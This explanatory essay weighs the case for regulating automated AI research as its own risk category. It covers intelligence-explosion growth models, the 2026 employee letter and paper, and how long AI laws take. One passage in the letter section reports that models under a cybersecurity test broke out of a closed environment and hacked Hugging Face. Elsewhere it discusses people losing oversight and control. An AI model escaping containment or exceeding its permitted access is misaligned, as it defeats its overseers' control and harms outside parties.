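# Automated AI research, the speed of governance and the case for a separate risk category

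## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems more capable, or cheaper to build and run. Frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do this work in a loop. Researchers pick an idea, engineers code it, the team trains small experimental models on specialised chips, and someone reads the results and decides what to try next. Ideas that work go into a large training run, which can last three months or more, and the developer then improves the resulting model with further training and better tools. AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do some or all of this work.

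Some AI research has already been automated. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic showing that AI systems' share of the code the company approves rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of R&D work that the systems carried out on their own, with people supervising only from a distance, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by that August. But writing code is only one part of research, so a system that writes 80% of the code has not done 80% of the research, and the people who do the rest still set much of the pace.

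Choosing what to try seems to be the hard part of research to automate. In issue 467 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a test by researchers from Princeton and several other institutions. They gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, then had the papers' authors grade the results as conference submissions. The agents solved the engineering problems, but the authors rejected both submissions because the experiments were poorly motivated and added nothing new. The sample is small, but it shows that full automation would have to include choosing worthwhile experiments. No step would then wait for a person, and the remaining limits would be chips, data and the time that experiments take.

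The worry is that, as developers approach that point, they could set off an intelligence explosion, which Chan and colleagues define as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on the software-driven kind, in which better algorithms, data and code produce the acceleration while the stock of chips stays roughly constant. A developer can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually requires factories and data centres that take years to build.

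### The five premises

The case for regulating research automation has five steps.

1. Automating AI R&D could greatly speed up AI progress.
2. Institutions have a response time (the time they need to notice a change, decide on a measure and put it into force) which they cannot shorten much.
3. Automation also weakens human supervision and understanding of the research.
4. So the time for decisions shrinks and may run out.
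5. Therefore legislators and regulators must make the rules in advance, and attach them to research automation itself.

Premises 1, 2 and 3 are claims of fact, and any of them could be false while the others hold. Premise 4 compares response time with the decision window, which is the time between the first usable warning of a danger and the point after which action no longer helps. Suppose a law takes two years to pass. If AI progress runs at ten times today's pace, which Chan and colleagues think possible within about a year and a half of full automation, the law passes after twenty years' worth of progress at today's rate. At double the pace, it passes after four years' worth. Whether either is too late depends on which dangers turn up in the meantime and how reversible they are, so premise 4 does not follow from the speed estimate alone. It could also be true if the speedup is less than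 tenfold.

Premise 3 shortens the window in a different way. If researchers no longer follow the work closely, the first usable warning comes later, so the window opens later even if progress does not speed up.

Premise 2 is a matter of degree, and even supporters of the argument treat it that way. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments speed up by safely using AI systems in policy work and keeping emergency plans ready. If that worked well enough, premise 4 would weaken. The argument depends on the claim that institutions cannot speed up as much as AI research might.

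Premise 5 contains two claims, that rules should be made in advance and that they should apply to research automation. The first is the natural answer to any danger that moves faster than a legislature. A government could accept it and reject the second by preparing for AI-assisted weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control while leaving the research process alone. Supporters of the second claim want a *standalone category*, meaning that a law or a company's safety framework treats AI R&D automation as a risk with its own thresholds and duties. Once a developer's systems did enough of the research or became good enough at it, the developer would have a duty such as filing a report, undergoing an outside audit or pausing, even if no test had found that the systems could help to build a weapon or break into a network. Research automation injures nobody by itself, so the case for the category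 has to be that automation reduces the time available for dealing with everything else.

### Older sources

Premise 1 is sixty years old. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1966) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." This condition is an early form of the worry about supervision in premise 3.

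Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, in a passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*. Nobody did, which does not refute the mechanism but is a reason to be careful with anyone's dates. The modern version of the argument also requires less than Good's. His machine had to beat every human at every intellectual task before the loop could start. The argument by Chan and colleagues requires only systems that do AI research at expert level, at a running cost like that of today's models.

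The best-known statement of the timing problem in premises 2 and 4 is the "dilemma of control" in David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early on, people can still redirect a technology but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the motor car. Changing its design would have been easy in 1908, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, and by the time it appeared people had built cities around the car.

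Writers on AI tend to cite Collingridge's dilemma without discussing his remedies. Genus and Stirling criticise the same omission in the literature on responsible innovation. Collingridge advised societies to keep several technical options open, to prefer technologies that tolerate error, and to favour decisions that they can later correct. Much of what people now propose for AI is a remedy of this kind, since it would give a government an option to slow down that it may never use. But a policy of correcting mistakes requires time between discovering a mistake and becoming unable to correct it, and premise 4 is that this time could disappear.

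The other half of the problem is that law changes more slowly than technology, which law professors and ethicists named the "pacing problem." *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects the results of Arizona State University's "Pacing Project" on this problem in nanotechnology, biotechnology, robotics, information technology and applied cognitive science. In the introduction, Andrew Askland gives the example of privacy rules, which legislators draft for a technology that has changed by the time the rules apply. In his chapter, Marchant describes how some problems stay under obsolete rules as a result, while others fall under no rules at all.

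*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on the technology-policy blog Technology Liberation Front, treats Collingridge's dilemma as in a sense a restatement of the pacing problem. This seems to overlook a difference between them. A faster legislature would ease the pacing problem, but it would not solve the early part of Collingridge's dilemma, which is that legislators don't yet know what the harms will be. Without that knowledge, they would only regulate badly sooner. The argument about research automation depends on both problems, because it holds that governments should prepare before the evidence is complete.

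### What research automation adds

In all of the older cases, such as nanotechnology, people did the research, so the technology advanced at their speed. A regulator who fell behind could expect the gap to grow at a fairly steady rate, and could hire more staff. If AI systems do AI research, each improvement can bring the next one sooner, and the gap between technology and law would widen faster over time.

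Chan and colleagues acknowledge that feedback is not new, since better computer chips run better chip-design software. They think AI may differ in how much of the work the feedback loop covers. A chip-design tool helps engineers who still do most of the thinking, while an AI that does research could replace them on more and more tasks.

The early stage would also be harder to see. A privacy regulator in 2011 could look at a website, but AI developers use new systems inside the company first (internal deployment), so a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside noticing. In Collingridge's dilemma, the public lacks knowledge early on because nobody has it yet, whereas here a few hundred people might have it and not be obliged to share it.

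AI that speeds up its own development might also speed up its own oversight. Chan and colleagues allow that AI systems could accelerate safety research and help societies adapt, but they doubt that this would be enough where protection depends on slow physical work. For example, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and inject it.

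### The letter and the paper of 2026

Two documents brought these strands together in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first was "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July from employees of the companies that build frontier models. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of a closed environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt. The break-in probably led more people to sign the letter, but it is evidence about control (premise 3) and hardly at all about speed, because the models were taking a cybersecurity test, not doing AI research.

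The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems. They add that competition presses every company and country not to slow down alone. They ask only that the US government support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They do not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that they "don't want a pause." Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they want the option of one, with support from a third party.

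SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day. The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list that evening (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), when 867 people had signed by name and 267 anonymously. Of the total, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August the total was 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

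People signed as individuals, listing their employer and often their job title, and at least one, a project manager at Meta, added that he did not speak for his company. OpenAI and Anthropic then each endorsed the letter as companies. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces their statements in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. He also cites a rough estimate by Andrew Trask, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's signed. So the letter is good evidence that many senior people inside the companies take premise 1 seriously, but it doesn't show what the 96% who didn't sign think.

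The signatories also disagreed with one another, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports from comments that some of them left. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not yet consider the current pace dangerous. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI questioned premise 5, saying he did not know whether automated AI R&D was "the right or only thing" for the government to learn to pace. From outside the companies, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that the text was "softpedaling" the danger, in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz.

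The paper by Chan and colleagues, which has 22 authors, followed on 28 September. In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) highlights Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer; and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The other authors include Yoshua Bengio, also a Turing Award winner, the philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek. The paper lists each author's affiliation but does not specify whether they write in a personal capacity, and nothing in it commits their employers.

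The letter and the paper are not independent warnings. Pachocki, Clark and Dawn Song put their names to both, and one of the paper's authors works at Guidelight, the nonprofit that helped organise the letter.

The authors argue that preliminary evidence suggests automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, and that the stakes justify preparing now, although much remains uncertain. They warn that capabilities may grow faster than society can steer or adapt, that people may lose oversight and control, and that whoever leads may escape the usual checks on power. They ask policymakers to track how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and prepare society for its effects. GovAI, the research institute where Chan works, lists a "speed limit on capabilities growth" among the possible constraints in its summary, *What If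 Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*

The paper goes further than the letter on both halves of premise 5. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures before an explosion and activate them as evidence comes in, because progress during one would outpace normal policymaking. They also find that existing reporting rules, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, either do not adequately cover a company's internal use of AI for research or do not specify which indicators it must report. They suggest stricter reporting and auditing for companies whose systems pass some threshold of AI R&D capability, and they leave the choice of threshold to policymakers. This comes close to a standalone category, though they do not use that term.

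## How much could automated research speed up AI progress?

Nobody has fully automated AI research yet, so every estimate of the speedup comes from a model of how research effort turns into progress, fitted to past data. In the newest model, from October 2026, automation leads to self-sustaining acceleration in about half of the simulations. Developers report that AI systems already do much of the research work, but independent measurements do not yet show faster progress.

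### How the loop works

After full automation, a developer could have as many AI researchers as its chips can run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. They divide the roughly ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text that language models read and write) that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day by the 500,000 or so that models produced in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. The estimate assumes AI systems that do expert work at today's running costs, and it counts all of OpenAI's capacity, including what it needs for its customers. Even the low end is far more than the thousands of human researchers that frontier companies employ.

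Better software can then reduce the computing power that each AI researcher needs, so that the same chips run more of them, or make each one more capable. Efficiency has improved quickly. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, although cheaper chips account for part of that. At the current rate of efficiency gains, they expect an automated workforce to grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

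Diminishing returns work against this acceleration. Researchers find the easy gains first, and they can find each one only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples from AI: developers have already removed duplicated text from the web pages used for training and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data. The next gain of the same size takes more work, so progress accelerates only if the workforce grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty.

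### The formula and a worked example

Chan and colleagues express this race in an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress at a given moment, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as the software improves. After full automation, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Chan and colleagues assume the same proportion when software makes AI systems more capable rather than more efficient, though they admit this is questionable.

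Putting E = kA into the equation gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. As A increases, the growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is 1, and falls if r is below 1.

For the numbers, Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill from three subfields of AI research, which average out at λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only about 76% as long as the last. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, which is roughly how long developers now take to double training efficiency through software alone. The rest follows:

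| Doublings of software quality | Months since full automation | Growth rate compared with today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 14.0 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 16.0 | 6.6 |
| 9 | 17.2 | 11.4 |

The pace of AI progress takes more than nine months to double, but less than eight more to reach ten times today's. At that point, about 17 months in, a year's worth of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

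The example starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any sudden jump when millions of AI researchers join a few thousand human ones. But the formula also fails over a long enough period, because with these numbers software quality would become infinite after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues accept that the mathematics breaks down in the limit, and that r must eventually fall below 1 because computing has physical limits. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

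### How reliable is the estimate of r?

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for the three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21). Two of the intervals extend below 1, so in those subfields the data are compatible with either an explosion or progress that fades after full automation.

The λ of 1.40 also looks too high. It means that doubling the number of researchers would raise the pace 2.6 times. Economists normally cap λ at 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Tadepalli keeps to this cap, and so does the philosopher Toby Ord (Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, then β must be 0.72, and tenfold speed arrives after about 23 months instead of 17. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, r falls just below 1 and the acceleration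 never starts. The first correction is probably the fairer one, since the data say more about the ratio of λ to β than about either number alone. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which crosses 1 at the same point.)

Chan and colleagues list other reasons why estimates of r could be wrong, including one that would make the true value lower. The estimates come from years when developers were also adding chips very quickly, and some software ideas help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. So some of the apparent return on research was a return on chips, and it would disappear if the stock of chips were fixed.

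Other omissions make the estimated value too low. Most estimates ignore gains that developers make after the main training run, through further training and better tools. The formula also treats a more capable AI researcher as equal to some number of ordinary ones, but even a large group of ordinary researchers may never match a brilliant one. If so, the formula understates the effect of gains in capability.

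Other errors could go either way. Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by counting the people who publish papers in a field, which is only a rough guide to who did the work. The estimates track how efficiently developers train models, whereas the size of an automated workforce depends on how efficiently they can run them. Economists have checked equations of this kind against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in the example.

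### Chips for experiments

The formula accounts for diminishing returns but not for anything else that could slow the loop. The most disputed omission is computing power for experiments. Automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas, and the number of chips hardly grows in a software-driven explosion.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask how easily research labour can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, more and better thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, for example by choosing experiments carefully or running smaller ones, and an explosion is possible if r is high enough. If it is below 1, the fixed stock of chips caps research effort, and an explosion would require each new idea to make the next one easier to find. Whitfill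 and Wu consider that fairly implausible, and if it were true, human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves.

Whitfill and Wu collected figures on staff, wages, chip prices and computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 observations in all. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken directly, these figures give an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make computing power and labour good substitutes. But the largest models also grew, so experiments near their size needed more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu count these near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, the elasticity falls to −0.10. This is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra research labour adds nothing without extra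 experiments.

The size of the speedup depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models, which is unclear. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments, and might get better at it. But a small experiment may show little about what works at the largest scale.

The data cannot settle the question either. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always one third of training computing. This implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different figure from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its R&D computing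 power for experiments and 10% for final training runs. The two figures may rest on different definitions of research and training, but a gap this wide still shows how little outsiders know about a quantity that the answer depends on.

### Data, and the tasks that people still do

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers get around this by having models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an AI system can change some code, run it and see whether training got faster. It suits biology less, because the feedback comes from slow and expensive laboratory work.

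An acceleration could therefore stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues show that the capabilities that help improve algorithms could accelerate without the broader ones that matter for the economy. AI systems might improve rapidly at software and mathematics but only slowly in messier fields.

Tasks that are hard to automate cause a different problem, because the slowest step eventually limits overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary computations. If both initially use the same amount of compute and AI reduces one of them to nothing, overall efficiency only doubles, then stops improving until AI also gets better at the other one. They expect such "growth spurts" because AI will very likely help more with some parts of model training than with others.

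Tadepalli, an economist at GovAI, builds this into a model of research as a large set of tasks. He separates capability, the share of tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI systems do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Models that merge the two imply that some number of first-year computing students would outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and he finds this implausible. In his model, neither kind of progress can replace the other. Efficiency gains alone make AI labour abundant on the tasks it can do, but the remaining human tasks limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same AI workforce is spread more thinly over more tasks.

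Progress in AI capability and progress in efficiency each have their own return to research effort, and the acceleration sustains itself only if both returns are above 1. AI doesn't have to automate every task, as long as the share that people must do keeps shrinking fast enough. From recent data, Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 on capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 on efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. The return on efficiency is the lower of the two in 80% of them, and published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produces an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

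Tadepalli's model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power they need for experiments and training, so a shortage of that would lower the 49% figure. He also counts any self-sustaining acceleration, however gradual, which is a weaker test than years of progress in months, and a return (r) of 1.07 is enough to meet it. How far r exceeds 1 matters about as much as whether it does, because in the formula of Chan and colleagues, with β and the first doubling unchanged, an r of 1.07 brings tenfold speed after about seven years and 47 doublings of software quality. Nobody knows whether software has that much room to improve.

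### The time a training run takes

Some steps in AI development take time no matter how capable the researchers are. The longest is probably the training run, which takes three months or more. In the worked example, every doubling of software quality from the third onwards takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. For that to happen, each run would have to produce several doublings, or developers would have to keep improving a model without training a new one. Chan and colleagues mention more efficient training and repeated improvement of the same model, but they do not know how far either can go.

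Ord analyzes how this delay affects the mathematics, calling the time for one trip around the feedback loop the *generation time*. The usual equations treat improvement as continuous, so they have no generation time, and any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at some date. If the loop instead has separate steps that each take at least some minimum time, only finitely many steps fit before any given date, so growth cannot become infinite no matter how much each step adds.

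In an old toy model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on chips whose speed they double in two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after takes six months, and so on, until the speed becomes infinite after four years. This requires each doubling to take half as long as the last, with no minimum time. Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers could make the time between generations arbitrarily short.

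Ord expects progress to go through a sequence of phases rather than accelerate to infinity. It would speed up while automation shortens the loop, settle into a fast but steady exponential once the loop cannot get any shorter, and finally level off. This gives governments little comfort because, as Ord points out, even a tenfold speedup with no further acceleration would produce a decade of progress each year.

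### What developers report

The models need an estimate of how much of the research AI systems do now. Nearly all of the figures come from the developers themselves, including Anthropic's figures of over 80% for code and 26% for R&D work. Anthropic also reports that the number of lines of code its engineers add per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

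These figures measure how much people use AI, and their productivity may have risen by much less. Among the productivity estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, Anthropic staff put their own gain at about fourfold in a survey published with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, put theirs at 1.4 to 2 times. People may misjudge their own gains, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. An influential 2025 METR study measured experienced programmers' speed and found that AI tools made them slower, though the tools have improved a great deal since.

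The best evidence from outside the companies is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. The time horizon at first doubled about every seven months. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months, while Tadepalli uses a range of four to seven. If the three-month trend continued, by the middle of 2028 AI systems could do projects that take a person several months. The newest values are uncertain because METR's current tasks only go up to 16 hours. Ord adds that the measure behaves like a failure rate. A system that never failed at this kind of task would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

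Results conflict on how well AI chooses what to try, which earlier looked like the hardest part to automate. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, and Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. The think tank IFP reports an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. Within five to seven days the models improved performance by 97%, against 23% for two human researchers. This seems to conflict with the test Clark described, in which the original authors rejected the work of AI agents as poorly motivated. One likely reason is that Anthropic's models had a number to improve, while the authors in the other test judged whether the work was worth doing. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people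 finish in hours or days.

### Is progress already accelerating?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to accelerate progress without more people or chips. They multiplied three numbers, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1.

The first is the return on research effort, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. The second is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms, which they put at about 6.5. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall score for AI models. The third is how much an extra point on that index raises research productivity. This is almost unknown, so they work backward and calculate that it would have to be about 15%. One point is roughly the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two successive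 versions of a model.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much productivity has actually risen per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any productivity gain from AI. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff claimed, that is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold rise over those 16 points. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough but seems to be strengthening.

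The gap between 9% and 15% makes this conclusion look more secure than it is. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, the return on research is about 2 and the threshold drops to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed. But if the real productivity gain is twofold, the gain per point is only about 4%, below both thresholds. Ord argues more generally that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a short period can neither confirm nor rule out that an explosion is under way.

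As of August 2026, IFP reports, Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speedup in the growth of AI capabilities. Anthropic's own benchmarking suggests that its Mythos models are on a new, steeper trend. Epoch AI's result deserves more weight because it compares models from many companies and has no product to promote. But a broad index would be slow to show an acceleration confined to coding and AI research, where Cunningham and colleagues expect one to begin. Developers have also been adding staff and chips throughout, so a steady trend may mean that AI is now helping to offset the rising difficulty of the work.

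These studies are also less independent of one another than they look. Whitfill co-wrote the estimates of r, the study of computing power and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. Tadepalli works at the same institute as Chan and thanks him for comments. If these researchers share a mistaken assumption, nobody in this small literature is well placed to notice it.

### Forecasts

Researchers took the explosion argument seriously well before these models existed. In the large survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers estimated the chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI doing nearly all research and development. The median answer was between 41% and 60%, and it had barely changed since 2016. But the question assumed the automation and covered all technology, so the answer doesn't give a date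 or a probability for AI research alone.

In August 2025, METR asked the panel the narrower question of how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times faster by 2029. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the software. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests. Two years at three times the pace would produce six years of progress at the earlier rate.

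Forecasts of automation itself are much higher. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. IFP reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic also expect full automation by 2028, and that a simple METR model projects AI doing more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Clark and the company leaders have businesses to promote, and METR's model extrapolates from trends, but these forecasts conflict less with those of the 2025 panel than they seem to, because automation and acceleration are different events. IFP considers it possible that full automation would only keep the present trend going. Even in the worked example, progress becomes three times faster only about 13 months after full automation, so a developer that fully automated its research at the end of 2028 would reach that speed in early 2030, after the panel's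 deadline.

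## How long do laws, regulations and international agreements take?

The second premise of the argument is that institutions need time to respond and cannot shorten that time much. This premise is easier to check than the claims about AI progress, because governments publish the dates when they propose, adopt and apply their rules. Response times calculated from those dates range from ten days to more than seven years, depending mainly on whether a suitable law already exists when the problem appears.

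A response has five stages. Someone in government notices the problem, officials or legislators draft a measure, a legislature or another authority adopts it, the measure enters into force, and an authority begins to enforce it. Only the later stages have reliable dates. The European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and sets duties for each level, formally began with the European Commission's proposal in April 2021. But the Commission had published a white paper on the subject in February 2020, so counting from the proposal leaves out at least fourteen months of noticing and drafting.

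### Laws on AI

The table shows the number of months, rounded, from each law's formal proposal to the date when an authority can first impose penalties. The first penalty may come much later. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require the developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

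| Measure | Proposal to final approval | Approval to entry into force | Entry into force to enforcement | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 37 | 2 | 24 | 63 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | 37 | 2 | 40 | 79 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI inside regulated products | 37 | 2 | 48 | 87 |
| California, SB 53 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10 | 12 | 0 | 22 |

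The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026. The 2021 proposal had no rules for these models. National governments added some in December 2022, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 44 months from then until enforcement are probably a fairer measure of how long the EU needs to respond to a new kind of AI than the time since the proposal. The EU also had a head start, because the bill was already halfway through the process.

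The high-risk figures are longer because the EU postponed its deadlines, which had been August 2026 and August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, that moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The EU can therefore change a law in about eight months when a fixed date forces it to, although this change gave the EU and companies more time.

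California's twelve months for SB 53 exclude an earlier attempt, SB 1047, which entered the legislature in February 2024 and which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. Counted from the first bill, the state took 23 months. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act three months after its introduction, but Governor Kathy Hochul took another six to sign it while she negotiated changes, with an effective date of January 2027. In Illinois, the audits that SB 315 requires do not begin until 2028.

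The state laws are also much narrower than the EU's, and one legislature and one governor can agree more easily than a parliament and 27 governments. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether American states are better at legislating. It does suggest that a law with few duties can pass in about a year and that a comprehensive one takes about five.

Chan and colleagues found gaps in the existing laws, so regulation of research automation has barely started. Legislators could amend these laws, as the EU has just done with its own, which would be quicker than writing new ones.

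### Why the stages take so long

The best evidence on the causes of delay comes from workplace safety, an older field of regulation. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, examined 58 federal safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010. They took more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. Officials and outside experts blamed the growing number of procedural steps, shifting priorities and a demanding standard of court review.

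The possibility of court review slows an agency down long before anyone sues. A US court can strike down a rule if the agency did not support it with evidence or ignored serious objections, so the agency collects studies, publishes a draft, invites comments and answers them before it issues the rule. Officials who expect a lawsuit from a rich industry will do this more thoroughly. For a technology whose harms are still mostly forecasts, the evidence that courts want may not exist yet. This is an example of the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's harms are hard to know early in its development.

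Divided powers add further delay, since any body whose agreement is needed can refuse. After Newsom vetoed one bill in California, exactly a year passed before he signed the next. In the EU, Parliament and the national governments each had to settle on a position on the AI Act before they could negotiate with each other, and they reached a deal in December 2023. Lawyers and translators then had to prepare the text in 24 languages, and the law entered into force almost eight months after the deal.

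The United States has no comparable federal law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any such law uncertain because different parties will control Congress and the White House from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special congressional panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

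Once a law is adopted, the speed of putting it into practice depends mostly on people and technical detail. The AI Act relies on a code of practice to spell out what developers of general-purpose models should do. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from about a thousand participants. It missed its May 2025 deadline and came out in July, three weeks before the duties began. Many EU countries were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. The EU postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready.

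Some of the delay is deliberate, because legislators usually give companies time to comply. For general-purpose models, this grace period and the wait for enforcement make up 24 of the 63 months. A sufficiently worried legislature could cut most of that with a single clause. It would be harder to shorten negotiations between the EU's institutions, or the time it takes to hire people who understand the models. Premise 2 is therefore weakest for the gap between passing a law and applying it.

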